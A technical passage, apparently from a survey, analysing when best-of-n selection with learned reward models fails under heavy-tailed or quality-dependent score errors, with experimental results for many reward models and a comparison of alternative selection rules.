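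If quality and error are independent and Gaussian, a fixed fraction of any lead in score reflects a difference in quality, on average. That fraction is one half when each has a standard deviation of 1.15 logits. The selected response then achieves 71% of the possible gain at every batch size (about 1.9 of 2.7 logits at n = 64 and 3.0 of 4.2 at n = 4,096), so sampling more responses always increases the expected gain.

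When quality and error both have heavy tails, an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme value of just one of them. For example, a response can score 10 through an even split (quality 5, error 5) or a lopsided one (quality 0, error 10). If both distributions are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely as the lopsided one. If both densities instead fall like exp(−√|x|), the lopsided split is 3.7 times as likely as the even one.

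A very high score usually comes from whichever component, quality or error, has the heavier tail. Suppose that the share of responses with quality above t falls like t^(−4), while the share with error above t falls like t^(−2). Then high quality is the reason for only about 1% of scores near 10 and about 0.01% of scores near 100. At a score of t, those few responses have a quality of about t, but they add only about 1/t to the average quality, and this contribution tends to zero as t grows. If the exponents were reversed, almost every high score would come from high quality. If the two tails were identical, about half of the top-scoring responses would have high quality, so average quality would still grow without limit as the score increased.

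*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) states two theorems that assume error and quality are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than usual) and quality has a tail that is lighter by more than a factor of t, average quality returns to that of a random draw as t grows. The factor must exceed t because the rare excellent responses have a quality of about t, so their share has to shrink faster than 1/t for their contribution to vanish. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no maximum, average quality grows without limit.

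The second theorem does not cover Laplace error. If the error has scale b and quality is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the expected quality of the selected response levels off at σ²/b above the average as more responses are sampled, although far better responses exist. For b = 1, a single choice under Luce's rule has the same limit.

| Independent quality and error | Average quality of the selected response as n grows |
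|---|---|
| Unbounded quality, Gaussian error | Grows without limit |
| Gaussian quality, Laplace error | Levels off above the average |
| Light-tailed quality, heavy-tailed error | Returns to the average |
| Both heavy-tailed, error much heavier | Returns to the average |
| Both heavy-tailed, quality heavier | Grows without limit |

"Catastrophic" here means that strong selection gives a result no better than no selection, not that the result is a disaster. In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa and Thomas explain that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill while learning another.

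If a response's score is its quality plus an independent error, accepting only responses that score above a threshold t cannot lower average quality. For any fixed error x, the threshold accepts only responses with quality above t − x, and removing the responses below a cutoff cannot lower the average of those that remain. Since this is true for every x, it is also true on average. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which form applies.

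Kwa and colleagues mainly study training, where the usual limit on how far a model may move from the original is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. They show that this penalty can fail to contain errors in the reward when those errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the share of responses scoring above t is t^(−3), and training raises the share above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The average score rises by more than 1, while the divergence is only about 0.013 nats. Raising the threshold further makes the divergence as small as desired without reducing the gain in score. If true quality is light-tailed, it barely changes, because the trained model behaves like the original nearly all the time.

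### Errors that depend on quality

The weakest assumption in these results is that the score's error is independent of the response's quality. A reviewer of Kwa and Thomas's post finds this implausible, because a proxy typically works in the situations that motivated it and fails in others. Such errors do not behave like random noise added to quality. A smiling face usually indicates a happy person, but not in a world full of smiling dolls. An expert can usually judge a research proposal well, but perhaps not one that contains very clever manipulation.

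Kwa and Thomas accept that the assumption fails in practice. They expect ambitious plans to vary more in quality and to be harder to evaluate, although some excellent work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check. Kwa and colleagues add that the obvious ways of weakening the assumption make the second theorem false.

One counterexample uses a proxy that is unbiased at every quality level. Quality is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is zero for responses with quality above 1 or below −1, and Gaussian with standard deviation 2 for the rest. The proxy scores excellent responses perfectly, but they are so rare that, among responses that score 5, mediocre ones with a large error outnumber them by about 4,800 to 1.

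The paper gives the limiting quality as 0, but it should be 1. Within the mediocre band, the error is Gaussian with the same spread everywhere, so an extreme score indicates a response at the top of the band. The example still supports the paper's point, because average quality would have grown without limit if the error had been independent.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, conclude that dependence between goal and discrepancy does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. Both are light-tailed in the counterexample, yet dependence makes improvement level off when it would otherwise continue without limit. Their conclusion therefore cannot hold for every form of dependence if the effect is judged by the quality of the selected response.

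Selection can also be worse than a random draw when the error in the score depends on the response's quality. Suppose that good and poor responses are equally common and that the errors are Gaussian. Good responses have quality 3 and errors with standard deviation 1, while poor responses have quality 0 and errors with standard deviation 2.

- At a score of 6, each response needs an error of 3 standard deviations, and the good response is twice as likely.
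- At a score of 9, the good response needs an error of 6 standard deviations and the poor one only 4.5. The poor response is now about 1,300 times as likely.

Gui and colleagues analyze the case where quality r is bounded and the score's error is Gaussian, with a standard deviation σ(r) that varies with quality. They prove that as the number of samples n grows, the quality of the selected response tends to the level at which σ(r) is largest. The logarithm of the density at a high score s contains the terms −s²/(2σ²) and s r/σ². The first grows faster in magnitude as s increases, so at extreme scores a larger σ outweighs any advantage in quality. Best-of-n therefore converges to the worst responses if σ is largest for them.

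In this test, quality was evenly distributed from −1.73 to 1.73, with an average of 0. The standard deviation of the error was about 7.4 times as large for the worst responses as for the best. When the correlation between score and quality was 0.5, the average quality of the selected response was highest with 4 samples and had fallen by 1.94 with 512. Because the highest average could not have exceeded 1.73, the average with 512 samples was below 0, which is worse than choosing a response at random.

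With a correlation of 0.8, the peak moved to n = 32 and quality later fell by 0.60, even though the proxy ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, quality did not clearly decline up to n = 512. When the researchers reversed the pattern and made errors largest for the best responses, quality was highest at n = 512 in every setting.

Gui and colleagues conclude that when good and poor responses have different score distributions, the selection depends first on which scores have the heaviest tail, then on which have the largest spread, and only then on which responses have the highest quality. A developer therefore cannot predict which responses a very large batch will return just from knowing that good responses score higher on average.

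### Right and wrong answers with different spreads

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies the same idea to answers that are either right or wrong. It models the scores of right answers and wrong answers with separate distributions. Best-of-n succeeds when a right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

Sampling two responses instead of one makes a right answer more likely to be returned if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. The same condition applies to one round of a knockout tournament. With Gaussian scores, this happens exactly when right answers have a higher mean score than wrong ones.

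In a large enough batch, the highest score comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, whatever the groups' means. The highest of n Gaussian scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ is about μ + σ√(2 ln n), so as n grows, a difference in σ eventually outweighs any difference in μ.

| Higher mean score | Larger spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises towards 100% |
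| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises at first, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0% |

If the scores of right and wrong answers have equal spreads, the selected response almost always comes from the group with the higher mean once the number of samples is large enough. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, tests with small batches show an improvement, but selection from large enough batches favors wrong answers. Yano and colleagues found this pattern in many reward models.

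They estimate the turning point by asking when the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score. Let μ_c and σ_c be the mean and standard deviation for right answers, and μ_w and σ_w those for wrong answers. Setting the two approximate maxima equal gives

μ_c + σ_c √(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 ln n),

so that √(2 ln n) = (μ_c − μ_w) / (σ_w − σ_c). Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

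n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

When the means differ by 1 and the spreads differ by 0.5, n* = exp(2), or about 7. If the spreads differ by 0.3 instead, n* = exp(5.56), or about 260, and if they differ by 0.2, n* is about 270,000. Small errors in measuring the spreads therefore change the estimate of n* greatly.

Yano and colleagues note that n* marks a crossover between the two maxima and is not the exact best batch size. They report that n* agrees well with the best batch size in simulations, but it can also differ from it greatly. The table shows approximate results when half of the answers are right, the gap is 1 and the scores of right answers have a standard deviation of 1.

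| Spread of wrong answers | n* | Best accuracy | n = 64 | n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 65%, at n = 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 1.3 | 260 | 71%, at n of about 15 | 69% | 48% |

In the second row, sampling 260 answers would yield a right final answer about 64% of the time, compared with 71% for 15. The formula overshoots because accuracy begins to fall well before the typical highest wrong score exceeds the highest right one.

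The calibration curve gives a better estimate of the best n. With a spread of 1.3, the share of right answers peaks at a score of about 2.4, which is the 95th percentile of all scores. For a batch of n, changes in the curve around quantile n/(n + 1) have the most weight, so this peak suggests a best n of about 18. With a spread of 1.5, the peak is at the 84th percentile, which suggests a best n of about 5.

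Even in the favourable case, imperfect scores make large batches much less useful than their number of right answers would suggest. If half of the answers are right, the chance that a batch contains no right answer halves with every extra sample. A selector that always recognised right answers would therefore fail in fewer than one in a thousand batches of 10. Yano and colleagues show that when scores are Gaussian and right answers have the larger spread, the failure rate falls only as a power of the batch size n. Gui and colleagues prove that it falls more slowly than any power when the spreads are equal. This is why the selector with Gaussian error in the earlier table still returned a wrong answer about 6% of the time at n = 4,096, when about 2,000 of the answers were right.

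## How often learned reward models fail among their top scores

Gui and colleagues found that top-scoring responses were worse than average in six of 65 combinations of reward model and task, all six in code generation. However, their batches held at most 32 responses, and the reward models date from 2024 or earlier. In tests with newer reward models and thousands of responses per problem, accuracy was still rising on average but falling on some problems.

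### Early measurements of score tails

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that optimising hard against a small reward model eventually lowered true quality. Heavy-tailed scoring errors could explain such a decline, so Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling-RM-7B-alpha (2023) and a smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B.

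Starling and the Pythia model each scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens (words or pieces of words). Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the written texts and the Pythia model's scores for the random strings looked roughly Gaussian. Starling's scores for the random strings had a heavier tail than a Gaussian, but it was unclear from the plots whether the tail was heavy in the strict sense.

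Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also used a search program to find high-scoring strings. The highest-scoring string got 2.24, while ordinary text averaged 0.33. Llama would write that string with probability about e^(−1340), so no feasible batch would contain it.

The researchers concluded that the errors were probably light-tailed too, since heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed. But they had no quality labels, so they measured only the scores, not the errors. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality explains the decline Gao and colleagues found, though they mention other possibilities, such as heavier-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models.

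In later results on a code task, choosing the program that Starling scored highest out of 32 was much worse than choosing one at random, so we can learn little from the score distribution alone.

### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

That result comes from the main experiment of Gui and colleagues, which used PPE, a public 2024 dataset for testing reward models. PPE contains about 510 prompts for each of five tasks and 32 responses to each prompt, each marked correct or incorrect. The tasks are mathematics problems (MATH), difficult science questions (GPQA), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and instructions that a program can check (IFEval). The responses came from Llama-3-8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o-mini.

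For 13 reward models, the researchers compared the share of correct responses among the four highest-scoring responses with the share among all 32. The top four had the lower share in six cases, all on MBPP+. The last column of the table shows how much accuracy falls between the best batch size and n = 32.

| Reward model, on MBPP+ | Pairwise accuracy | Top four compared with all 32 | Best n | Loss by n = 32 |
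|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | 38.7% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus clearly improved selection at first and then made it worse, with a loss of 5.9 points (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). For the last four models in the table, the pick from any batch of two or more programs was worse than a random program, because these models ordered correct and incorrect programs less accurately than chance. Their problem was therefore not confined to the highest scores.

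After a correction for the number of tests, the harm was still statistically clear in four of the six cases (Eurus, Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron). But the Eurus result depends on how many responses count as top-scoring. Its top four were worse than average, while its top eight were 0.3 points better.

The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The four programs that Eurus scored highest were correct 13.0 points more often than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. With Claude 3 Haiku's programs, accuracy also fell by 17.8 points between the best batch size and n = 32. The other five reward models also did well on some language models' programs and badly on others'. A developer who changes the language model therefore has to retest the reward model.

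The incorrect programs with high scores looked more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer and slightly more likely to be valid Python, define the required function and include a description of it. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to have explanatory text around the code. This suggests that the reward models favored the appearance of good work, but Gui and colleagues describe these differences without claiming that they caused the high scores. Length alone would be a bad guide, since the top responses chosen by a deliberately crude scorer that rewarded verbosity were worse than average on all five tasks.

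### Scoring answers without the question

In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and the 1,319 problems in GSM8K. Four reward models, Tulu-3 8B and three from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series, scored every answer once with the question and once without it. This gave 16 sets of results across the two datasets.

Accuracy peaked before n = 256 in 13 of the 16 cases, but in 12 of these the later decline was too small to distinguish from chance. On GSM8K the best n was always between 4 and 32, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points after that. Sampling hundreds of answers there instead of a few dozen had no measurable benefit or harm.

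The exception was Tulu on MATH-500 when it received only the answer. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 points at n = 256. The missing question may have caused the drop, but so may the format, because the researchers had also presented the answer as a message from the user instead of the assistant. They therefore ran two more tests that kept the usual format. One replaced each question with the words "[Question omitted]", and the other used a question from a different problem.

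| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Pairwise accuracy | Best n | Loss by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 points (not significant) |
| Answer only, as the user's message | 58.1% | 4 | 6.0 points |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 69.8% | 96 | 0.8 points (not significant) |
| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | 16 | 1.0 points (not significant) |

Tulu did nearly as well without the question when the format was right, so the missing question was not enough to cause the failure. The unusual format probably contributed. A developer could make the same mistake by accident, so the result is a reason to check how a program passes text to its reward model. It is weaker evidence of what happens when the input is correct.

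Tulu ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly when given the answers without the question, so much of its scoring must depend on how a solution is written or whether it is consistent. These features are often informative in mathematics.

### Why a small pool can miss a failure

A pool of 32 responses per prompt provides little evidence about how a reward model behaves in larger batches. If a reward model's only errors were in the top 0.1% of its scores, they could ruin selection at n = 4,096, as calculated earlier. At n = 32, the same errors would lower accuracy by at most 3 points, which is less than the statistical uncertainty for Eurus of about 4 points either way.

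Testing more prompts makes the estimates more precise but does not fully solve the problem. With 512 prompts and 32 responses to each, about 16 of the 16,384 responses would be in the top 0.1% for their prompt. Each would be the highest-scoring of its 32, but so would nearly 500 responses outside the top 0.1%. The scores may not distinguish the two groups, because scores for different prompts are not on a common scale.

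A pool of 256 can also miss errors further up the ranking. If only the top 0.01% of scores were wrong, accuracy at n = 256 could fall by at most 2.5 points, again about as large as the uncertainty in the MATH-500 experiment. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising accuracy curve beyond the pool size.

### Ten thousand responses per problem

Yano and colleagues used much larger pools. They started from a public collection of responses to problems in mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. They scored the responses with six reward models chosen from the top ranks of RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark. Four of the six belonged to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They then drew batches of up to 8,192 responses and averaged the results over 1,000 draws.

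Six reward models scored answers from three combinations of problem set and language model, giving 18 cases. Right answers had the higher mean score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. When both conditions hold and scores are Gaussian, accuracy first rises and later falls towards zero as more responses are sampled.

How soon accuracy falls as the batch grows varies greatly. The table applies the earlier formula to some of the published figures to calculate n*, the batch size at which the highest score among wrong responses typically reaches the highest score among right ones.

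| Reward model and problems | Mean score, right / wrong | Standard deviation, right / wrong | n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, GSM8K | 0.42 / −0.86 | 0.61 / 1.14 | about 18 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 6.4 / 2.5 | 1.5 / 2.7 | about 125 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, MATH (Pythia-12B) | −0.78 / −5.2 | 4.36 / 4.47 | too large to reach |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B, MATH (Llama-3-8B) | 17 / 11 | 5.9 / 4.7 | no crossover |

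These values are only a rough guide because the formula applies to one problem at a time. They may also exaggerate the danger on GSM8K, where the scores of wrong answers had a longer tail below the average than above it for all six reward models. Part of the large variance therefore comes from answers with unusually low scores, which best-of-n never selects. The variance does not measure how often wrong answers get unusually high scores.

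The researchers also tested which standard distributions fit the scores, using Pythia-12B's answers to MATH problems. For the three Skywork reward models based on Qwen3, a Gaussian passed the test for the wrong answers' scores on 9% to 23% of problems. Student's t distribution, which allows heavier tails, passed on only slightly more (9% to 27%). A skewed version of the Gaussian passed on 41% to 55%, so skew seems to be a more common departure from the Gaussian than heavy tails.

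On 70.8% of individual problems, the researchers found that right answers had a higher mean score but wrong answers had a larger variance. If scores were Gaussian, accuracy on all of these problems would eventually fall to zero as n increased. Yet accuracy over all problems was still rising at n = 8,192 for the four reward models in the next table. The table's last two columns cover only the problems on which the researchers found a decline.

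| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | n = 8,192 | Problems with a decline, n = 32 | n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Drawing 256 times as many responses raised overall accuracy by only 3 to 6 points. The declines were most frequent with another reward model, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B.

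Most of the decline came after n = 256. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy on the affected problems was 15.8% at n = 32 and 16.3% at n = 256, so a test that stopped at 256 responses per problem would have missed the decline. Accuracy then fell to 13.3% at n = 2,048 and 3.7% at n = 8,192.

Some of the steep fall at the end comes from the way the affected group was chosen. At n = 8,192, a batch drawn from 10,000 responses usually contains one of the same few top scorers, so a problem can end up in that group because a single wrong answer happened to score highest. The figures for all problems do not have this bias.

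The reward models in this experiment were newer than those in PPE, but most of the responses came from old language models such as Pythia-12B and Llama-3-8B. None of these experiments used a frontier model of 2026 as a judge. The published accuracy figures combine programming with mathematics, so they don't show whether newer reward models still fail on MBPP+.

### Pairwise accuracy as a warning sign

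In PPE, standard benchmarks predicted failures among the top scores, so these failures were related to ordinary accuracy. Gui and colleagues split the prompts in each of the 65 cases into halves. They used one half to measure the risk and choose a smaller batch size, and the other to check whether it reliably beat n = 32. It did in 9 of 130 tests, eight of them on MBPP+.

Three measures of failure risk were compared by AUC, the probability that a measure assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen case without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The quality of the top four responses reached 0.983 and pairwise accuracy 0.972, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The spread of the highest scores, which requires no correctness labels, reached only 0.355. This is consistent with the results for Starling, whose scores looked harmless until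 they were compared with the correct answers.

Pairwise accuracy worked so well because every reward model with a clear problem was also inaccurate overall. None of the six cases on MBPP+ had a pairwise accuracy above 54%. In theory, a reward model that orders most pairs correctly but fails among its highest scores is more worrying, and a pool of 32 is poorly suited to finding one.

Responses without an answer key are harder to test. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, took 100 requests for help from an Anthropic dataset and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write 256 responses to each. GPT-4 graded every response ten times, and the average grade served as its true quality. Ten reward models then ranked the responses. Most were small or based on Llama 2, and they are old by 2026 standards.

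Selecting the top quarter of responses by GPT-4's own grades would have given responses 18.4% better than average. Starling, the best of the ten reward models, achieved a 6.3% improvement, about a third as much. The weakest, based on Pythia 1.4B, achieved 3.2%.

How well pairwise accuracy predicted these results depended on the pairs used to measure it. Accuracy on the dataset's own human-labelled test pairs barely predicted the quality of a model's top quarter, with a rank correlation of 0.12 (calculated from the published table). RAFT-3B had by far the highest accuracy (83.3%) but the second-worst top quarter, which led Chen and colleagues to suspect that its training data had included the test pairs.

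Accuracy on pairs drawn from the 256 responses was a much better guide, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Some of that agreement is automatic because both figures use the same responses and GPT-4 grades. Two reward models had accuracies below 43% on these pairs even though their top quarters were better than average, which is hard to explain. Without those two, the correlation is still 0.81. A developer should therefore measure accuracy on responses from the language model that will supply the batches rather than rely on a public leaderboard.

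Even this better measure failed to reveal problems among the highest-scoring responses. The reward models with the second- and third-highest accuracy on these pairs were DeBERTa-0.3B and a model that averages five scores. With both, average quality started to fall as the selection narrowed from the top quarter towards the few highest-scoring responses. The curves are noisy at that end because there were only 100 prompts, so it is uncertain exactly where quality starts to fall.

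### How true quality is distributed

These experiments measure how well scores identify good responses. The guarantees for pairwise selection also depend on how much the best responses exceed the rest in true quality, and there is much less evidence about that.

For problems with an answer key, all right answers tie for best, so the distribution is simple and only the share of right answers matters. Every task in PPE and in the experiment of Yano and colleagues has an answer key, so these tests don't cover cases where one response is far better than all the others.

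For graded text, Chen and colleagues' results put the top quarter 18.4% above average. If GPT-4's grades for one prompt are roughly Gaussian, this implies a standard deviation of about 14% of the average grade, or one point when the average is 7 out of 10. The shape of the upper tail remains unknown. The scale stops at 10, so the grades are bounded even if there is no limit to how reliably readers prefer one response to another. Two letters that both receive a 9 could be nearly equal, or one could win 95% of direct comparisons.

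Experts in the study by Ma and colleagues also graded proofs on a capped scale, but many batches contained no complete proof. More sampling could still have found much better proofs for those problems, whereas when most responses fulfil a request well, the best may be only slightly better than the rest.

Learned reward scores cannot fill this gap, because the shape of their tail depends partly on how developers chose the training pairs. Estimating the tail in logits would require many direct comparisons among the best responses to the same prompt, which none of these experiments collected.

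Code speed might behave differently from either. A response that uses a much better algorithm could run hundreds of times faster than the usual solution, which would give the speed-ups a long upper tail. This is a conjecture, because MBPP+ records whether a program passes its tests but not how long it takes to run. The shape would also depend on whether speed is measured as a ratio or as time saved, since a program that is many times faster may save only a few milliseconds. A developer can time the programs directly and would not need a preference model to find the fastest one.

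## Selection rules that do not always take the top score

If a reward model's highest scores are unreliable, always returning the top-scoring response is risky. A selector can instead draw a response at random and give the better-scoring ones a higher chance. In a large batch, the expected quality of its pick is

∫₀¹ Q(u) w(u) du,

where Q is the calibration curve and the weight w(u) is the factor by which the rule changes a response's chance at score quantile u, compared with a random pick. Under best-of-n, w(u) is n u^(n−1), which changes with n, whereas most alternatives keep the weight roughly fixed as the batch grows. This limits the damage from bad top scores, but also the gain from good ones.

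### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n returns response i, with score s_i, with probability

exp(β s_i) / Σ_j exp(β s_j).

At β = 0 this rule picks a response at random, and as β grows it approaches best-of-n. With β = 1 and scores in logits, it is Luce's rule applied to the scores.

How well soft best-of-n protects against bad scores depends on the scale of the scores. If a reward model scores one faulty response 20 points above all the others, soft best-of-n with β = 1 still returns that response almost every time. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts each score to its quantile among responses to the same prompt, so that no response can score far above the next.

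With quantile scores, soft best-of-n weights a large batch in nearly the same way as best-of-n with n = β. For β = 64, about 47% of the weight is on the top 1% of scores, whether the batch has a thousand responses or a million. If the scores are perfect, the selected response's average quantile stays at about 1 − 1/β, or 98.4%. A developer who knew the right β could get almost the same result with less compute by sampling about β responses and taking the best. Soft best-of-n is useful mainly because it protects someone who has already sampled too many responses.

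Aminian and colleagues also bound how far each rule can fall short of the best possible quality. The bound for best-of-n depends on the largest squared error in any response's score. The bound for soft best-of-n instead uses an average of the squared errors that gives large errors extra weight but never exceeds the largest. It also has an extra term, (ln C)/β, where 1/C is the chance that the language model writes a best response. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the extra term is 0.11 at β = 64 and 0.86 at β = 8, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. Smoothing improves the bound only when it reduces the error term by more than the extra term adds, and a better bound does not guarantee a better response.

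In their experiment, a one-billion-parameter language model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, and a model judge rated the answers for harmlessness. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse in large batches and smoothing reduced the decline, but harmlessness stayed between about 0.48 and 0.52 under every setting. A stronger reward model raised it above 0.8, a far larger effect than changing the selection rule had.

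### The chi-squared rule

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proposed a more cautious rule called inference-time pessimism. It maximises the average score minus a penalty, λ times the chi-squared divergence from the original language model. That divergence is the average of (w − 1)², and setting the derivative to zero gives

w = max(0, s − c) / (2λ),

where the cutoff c makes the weights average 1. The rule never returns a response that scores below c, and above c the weight rises in a straight line. If c is 0, a response with a score of 20 is twice as likely to be returned as one with a score of 10. Under soft best-of-n with β = 1, it is about 22,000 times as likely.

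The chi-squared rule's guarantee does not get worse as the batch grows. However, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reports that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, either because it returned better responses or because it needed fewer samples. (Adam Block is an author of both papers.) The chi-squared rule is also harder to run, since the program has to estimate the cutoff and then accept or reject candidates at random.

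### Best-of-Tails

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the amount of caution for each prompt. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and give a response with score s a weight proportional to

[1 + (q − 1) s/λ]^(1/(q − 1)),

where q lies between 1 and 2. (The paper calls this parameter α, which here means the endpoint exponent.) As q approaches 1, the rule becomes soft best-of-n with β = 1/λ. At q = 2 the weight is 1 + s/λ, a straight line. For evenly spread scores and λ = 0.1, the pick's average score quantile in a large batch is 90% at q = 1, 70% at q = 1.5 and 64% at q = 2.

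The program chooses q by estimating how many responses crowd near the maximum score. The paper assumes that a score's distance from the maximum, 1 − s, follows a Beta(1/κ, 1) distribution, so that

P(1 − s ≤ u) = u^(1/κ).

The score s is bounded and 1/κ is its endpoint exponent, so a large κ means that many responses score close to the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call the score "heavy-tailed" when κ is large, but that name fits only the transformed score 1/(1 − s), which follows a Pareto distribution with tail index 1/κ. If true quality had the same distribution as s, κ above 1/2 would be the crowded case, in which a large round robin almost never returns the best response.

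This transformation allows the program to use the Hill estimator, a standard method for measuring Pareto tails. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest, the estimate from the top K responses is

κ̂ = (1/K) Σ ln [ (1 − s_(K+1)) / (1 − s_(i)) ], for i from 1 to K.

Hsu and colleagues set K to about √n, which is 8 for a batch of 64. If the Beta model is exact, the estimate is correct on average, with a standard error of κ/√K, or about 35% of κ when K is 8. They warn that the estimate can be noisy for batches below 50. The program then sets

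q = 1 + κ̂ / (κ̂ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median estimate over all prompts. The table uses κ₀ = 0.1, the value in the paper's example with open-ended requests.

| κ | Endpoint exponent 1/κ | Share of responses in the top tenth of the score range | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1% | 1.83 |
| 1 (uniform) | 1 | 10% | 1.91 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 32% | 1.95 |

What counts as "heavy" therefore depends on the other prompts. With this κ₀, a prompt with κ = 0.5 gets a nearly linear rule, even though only 1% of its responses are near the maximum.

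When scores are crowded near the maximum, the argument for caution is that strong selection has little left to gain. Under the Beta model, the average score is 1/(κ + 1) below the maximum, or 0.09 for κ = 10, so strong selection can raise the score by at most that much while still exposing the user to its errors. It can gain much more when high scores are rare. The paper's introduction associates heavy tails with "substantial headroom for exploration", but in the paper's model they leave the least headroom.

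The rule may also mishandle the errors that earlier sections found most dangerous. Suppose the fixed maximum is 100, 63 responses score between 0 and 5, and one faulty response scores 60. The Hill estimate is then about 0.11, compared with 1 for evenly spread scores. Best-of-Tails would treat this batch as much lighter-tailed and select more aggressively, even though a heavy-tailed error would produce this kind of isolated, extreme score. The estimate also depends on the maximum the developer chooses, whereas best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

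Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and competition mathematics. They combined three language models with four reward models and varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024. As the batch grew, accuracy typically rose and then fell under best-of-n and soft best-of-n, but levelled off early under inference-time pessimism. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher peak than inference-time pessimism and avoided the later decline. It beat every other rule in some combinations, such as Mistral-7B with a two-billion-parameter reward model on competition mathematics. In others it only matched best-of-n or inference-time pessimism, so the gain was less uniform than Hsu and colleagues suggest when they write that it "consistently outperforms" them.

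The comparison with inference-time pessimism may also be unfair. Hsu and colleagues' formula for it has no cutoff c. When scores are evenly spread, linear weighting without a cutoff cannot raise the average pick above the 67th percentile, however small λ is. If the experiments used that formula, the formula itself made the baseline level off early.

On open-ended requests, Best-of-Tails again kept its gains in large batches, but another learned reward model served as the measure of true quality. The language models in these tests had at most seven billion parameters and are old by 2026 standards.

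### Voting among the winners

*Majority of the Bests* (2025) describes a rule for problems with a short final answer, such as a number. Best-of-n may return the right answer only 40% of the time and still return it more often than any single wrong answer. The program therefore draws many smaller batches from the responses it already has, picks the highest-scoring response in each, and returns the most common final answer among those picks.

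The smaller draw size is essential. If the program drew 64 responses with replacement from a batch of 64, the top scorer would appear in about 63% of the draws, so its answer would always win the vote. In draws of 8, it appears in only 12%. An answer shared by the second- and third-ranked responses then wins about 20% of the draws and beats the top scorer's answer if no other response shares it. With draws of size 1, the rule would be ordinary majority voting.

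In tests on five benchmarks with three language models and two reward models, *Majority of the Bests* improved on best-of-n in 25 of the 30 combinations. The rule helps only when several responses share an answer. The 64 letters are all different, so the highest-scoring one would still win the most draws.

### Sampling fewer responses

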